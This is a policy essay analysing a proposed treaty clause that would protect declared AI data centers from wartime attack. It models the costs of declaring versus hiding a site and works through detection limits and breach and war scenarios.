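Small host states such as the UAE and Bahrain would gain the most from signing and give up the least, because they have valuable sites and little wish to bomb anyone else's. Signing would protect them little unless Iran also signed. The United States and China would each give up the right to destroy a rival's best computing in a war, and the Pentagon would have to keep its work out of the largest commercial sites. The two countries would presumably accept those terms only as part of an AI agreement they wanted for other reasons. A weaker state might refuse because it relies on being able to hurt a richer enemy, which is the reason Pakistan gave India. Russia might sign or refuse, since Ukraine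 has shown that Russia's few supercomputers are vulnerable too.

### When declaring pays

For an owner or government deciding where to put its next data center, the choice between declaring and hiding comes down to cost. Declaring is cheaper than hiding if

a′dL + C < ahL + K

L is the site's value. An enemy tries to attack the site during its life with probability a if it is unprotected and a′ if it is protected. An attempt succeeds with probability d on a declared site and h on a hidden one. Hiding costs K and openness costs C, which includes leaked secrets and customers lost because they dislike inspectors.

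Suppose the site is worth $30 billion, far more than the example with 70,000 chips. Let a be 0.10, a′ 0.05, h 0.5, d 0.9 and K $1 billion. All these figures are invented. The declared site then has an expected loss of $1.35 billion. The hidden site has an expected loss of $1.5 billion and costs another $1 billion to hide. Declaring is cheaper if openness costs less than $1.15 billion, or just under 4 percent of the site's value.

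If protection deters no one, so that a′ equals a, the declared site's expected loss rises to $2.7 billion. That is more than the $2.5 billion cost of hiding, so declaring doesn't pay even if openness is free.

The formula leaves out a third choice, which is to build in the open and declare nothing. That choice costs adL, or $2.7 billion here. The table compares the costs of all three choices, in billions of dollars, under different assumptions.

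| Assumption | Hide | Stay exposed, declare nothing | Declare, before the cost of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2.50 | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| Protection deters no one (a′ = 0.10) | 2.50 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Enemy can find and hit hidden sites more easily (h = 0.8) | 3.40 | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| Declaration reveals an army tenant (a′ = 0.15) | 2.50 | 2.70 | 4.05 |
| Major war (a = 0.6, a′ = 0.5) | 10.00 | 16.20 | 13.50 |

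With the starting figures, hiding a site leaves its owner only $0.2 billion better off than leaving it exposed. For a site worth less than $25 billion, hiding costs more than it saves, so the owner would build in the open even without immunity. Immunity would lower the risk of attack on such a site and perhaps bring some openness, but it wouldn't prevent any hiding.

In the war row, an attack is likely, so the cost of hiding (K) hardly matters, and declaring beats hiding only if protection cuts the chance of attack by more than a third. The required cut rises to about 44 percent as K becomes negligible.

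These calculations assume the owner cares only about its own site. A state in an AI agreement would also face consequences if caught with a hidden site, which raises K. A state that wanted secret computing to win a war might value it at far more than its price.

### What an owner gives up by declaring

The value of h depends on how well outsiders can find data centers. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, reports that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which it estimates at about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The 10-megawatt figure comes from earlier research. Cooling equipment most clearly distinguishes a data center from other buildings.

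Public information already reveals a lot about where AI chips are. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate buildings that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It looked only for large, visible sites, so the other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a location. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner, so there could be many secret sites. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch does.

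The 10-megawatt figure assumes that nobody is trying to fool the satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers the extreme case of a state trying to hide a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. The cluster would need up to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 2 to 9 hectares.

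Once the cluster was running, outsiders would have trouble noticing it. Currents would usually dilute the heat before satellites could detect it. A floating microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the hum of the transformers, which would probably put it inside the other state's territorial sea. Even then, the hum would sound like that of an offshore wind farm or pumping station.

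Building the cluster and keeping it running are the hard parts. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs, so analysts could watch them. Training runs are also interrupted often. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many common repairs require unplugging parts by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide computing in a mine with its own power supply, or in a building that looks like an ordinary factory.

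This leaves h very uncertain for a site that a government disguises from the start. Inside a factory-like shell, 100 megawatts of chips would still need cooling, and an infrared image might reveal the site. Burying the site makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it costs far more than the $1 billion in the example if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about construction costs. The United States also bombed Fordow in 2025 even though it was underground.

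Hiding will also get harder if an agreement starts to track chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden computing is the first part of verification to fail as the permitted size falls. But they also argue that once every new chip is under control, inspectors only have to find the chips that existed at the start. A state could then fill a secret site only with chips from its old stock. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because many small sites may one day be able to train a model together. The offer of immunity is therefore most useful before tracking begins, when a state is deciding which of its existing chips to declare.

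None of this uncertainty applies to a campus that satellites have already photographed. Its owner cannot hide it and can only choose whether to declare it. Either way d is 0.9, and publishing the location does the owner almost no harm, because a rival that already has the coordinates gains little from the list. Even if protection deters nobody, the expected loss is $2.7 billion with or without a declaration, as the second row of the table shows.

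Declaring use is different because satellite images can show a site's cooling units but not whether its chips are training a commercial model, serving a bank or sorting targets. An owner that opens its customer records and lets inspectors rerun its jobs may lose secrets worth more than the $1.35 billion that protection saves in the example. If a state with a hidden army tenant makes a declaration, it also loses the legal benefit of the enemy's doubt, which in the fourth row adds $1.35 billion of expected loss compared with silence. An honest civilian site gains from a declaration if it can keep the cost of openness low. A state with army tenants in its data centers should move them out before it declares anything.

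This suggests offering disclosure of locations and inspection separately. States could publish the locations of their largest sites now, giving up little, and negotiate over inspection of what happens inside. Publishing locations alone would not earn immunity under the draft, but it would let each side check whether the other's list had missed or hidden any sites that satellites had already found.

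### A false accusation

Suppose the United States and China have adopted the draft clause, and China claims that the American site with 70,000 chips is running targeting models. The panel asks the resident inspectors to investigate. They go through the site's records, rerun a sample of the jobs and check who pays the bills. If they find nothing after three days, the panel says so publicly.

China could still attack, but it could no longer claim to be unsure what the building did. Iran would have found it harder to maintain its shifting explanations in 2026 against a ruling like that. The procedure also handles a planted breach. If a Chinese agent rented a few servers under a false name for a military front company, the owner would have 72 hours to evict the customer and would lose nothing.

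The procedure works less well if China's evidence comes from a spy inside the Pentagon. China would not expose its source, and the inspectors might find nothing because the army had already left. Each government would then distrust the other more. A rival could also make accusations just to get inspectors into the customer records, so the panel should tell the accuser only whether it found a breach, and perhaps limit how often one state may complain.

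### A real breach

The clause has to deal with two kinds of cheating. In the milder one, the American army rents 3,000 chips at the listed site during a crisis and uses them to analyze satellite images. The panel rules against the United States and gives the army 72 hours to leave. If the army leaves, the site keeps its immunity, but the army has gained three more days of analysis, which could matter a great deal during an offensive. In the meantime, China could cut the army's outside data links if it can do so without hitting the site. If the army stays, the site loses its listing and becomes a military objective under the ordinary rules, as it would have been without the clause.

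In the more dangerous case, the owner starts a training run 100 times over the limit. The run would take about 17 days if nobody intervened, but a resident inspector should notice it on the first day. The inspector then has the power shut off, and the other parties decide on penalties while the chips are off.

If armed guards stop the inspector, the clause provides no lawful response that is fast enough. The panel can delist the site, but a data center that trains a forbidden commercial model is still a civilian object. Other governments would know about the violation 16 days before the run finished, which is much better than learning of it from satellite images. They might use those days for an ultimatum, a cyberattack or a missile strike, depending on how frightened they were. They would probably break the clause's ban on hacking first.

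### A war about something else

If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, neither would have accused the other of breaking the AI agreement, and both would have large listed sites within range of the other's weapons. American and Chinese inspectors would go home. The agency would need neutral staff ready to replace them and a rule for when those replacements are forced out. A sensible rule would suspend a site's listing, after a warning, if the host expels the inspectors, but keep the listing if enemy bombing drives them out. Otherwise an attacker could end a site's immunity by making it too dangerous to inspect.

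A Völkerrechtsblog post on nuclear plants raises the question of whether the law can require restraint before the danger becomes irreversible. The clause is meant to do that for data centers. Generals would have to leave the sites off their target lists in peacetime, and the army would have to build its own computing facilities, separate from the protected sites, before it needed them.

The clause is most likely to hold in a short war. India and Pakistan fought for four days in 2025 without a confirmed deliberate attack on each other's nuclear sites, although fear of fallout helped. In a long war, both sides are increasingly tempted to break the clause. The host's army may run short of chips and want to use the 70,000 at the protected site. The enemy may run short of other targets, want revenge, or decide that the site helps fund the war. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for more than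 four years when they began their campaigns against data centers in the autumn of 2026. They had not promised to spare them, and longer-range drones may explain the timing better than fading restraint does. But it is hard to imagine that such a promise between them would have held through that autumn.

Before signing, each government would ask how long the other would keep the promise. A government that expected a war of a few weeks could reasonably leave its largest sites in the open. One that expected years of fighting would be closer to the situation in the bottom row of the table, and would want to bury at least some of its chips regardless of the treaty.
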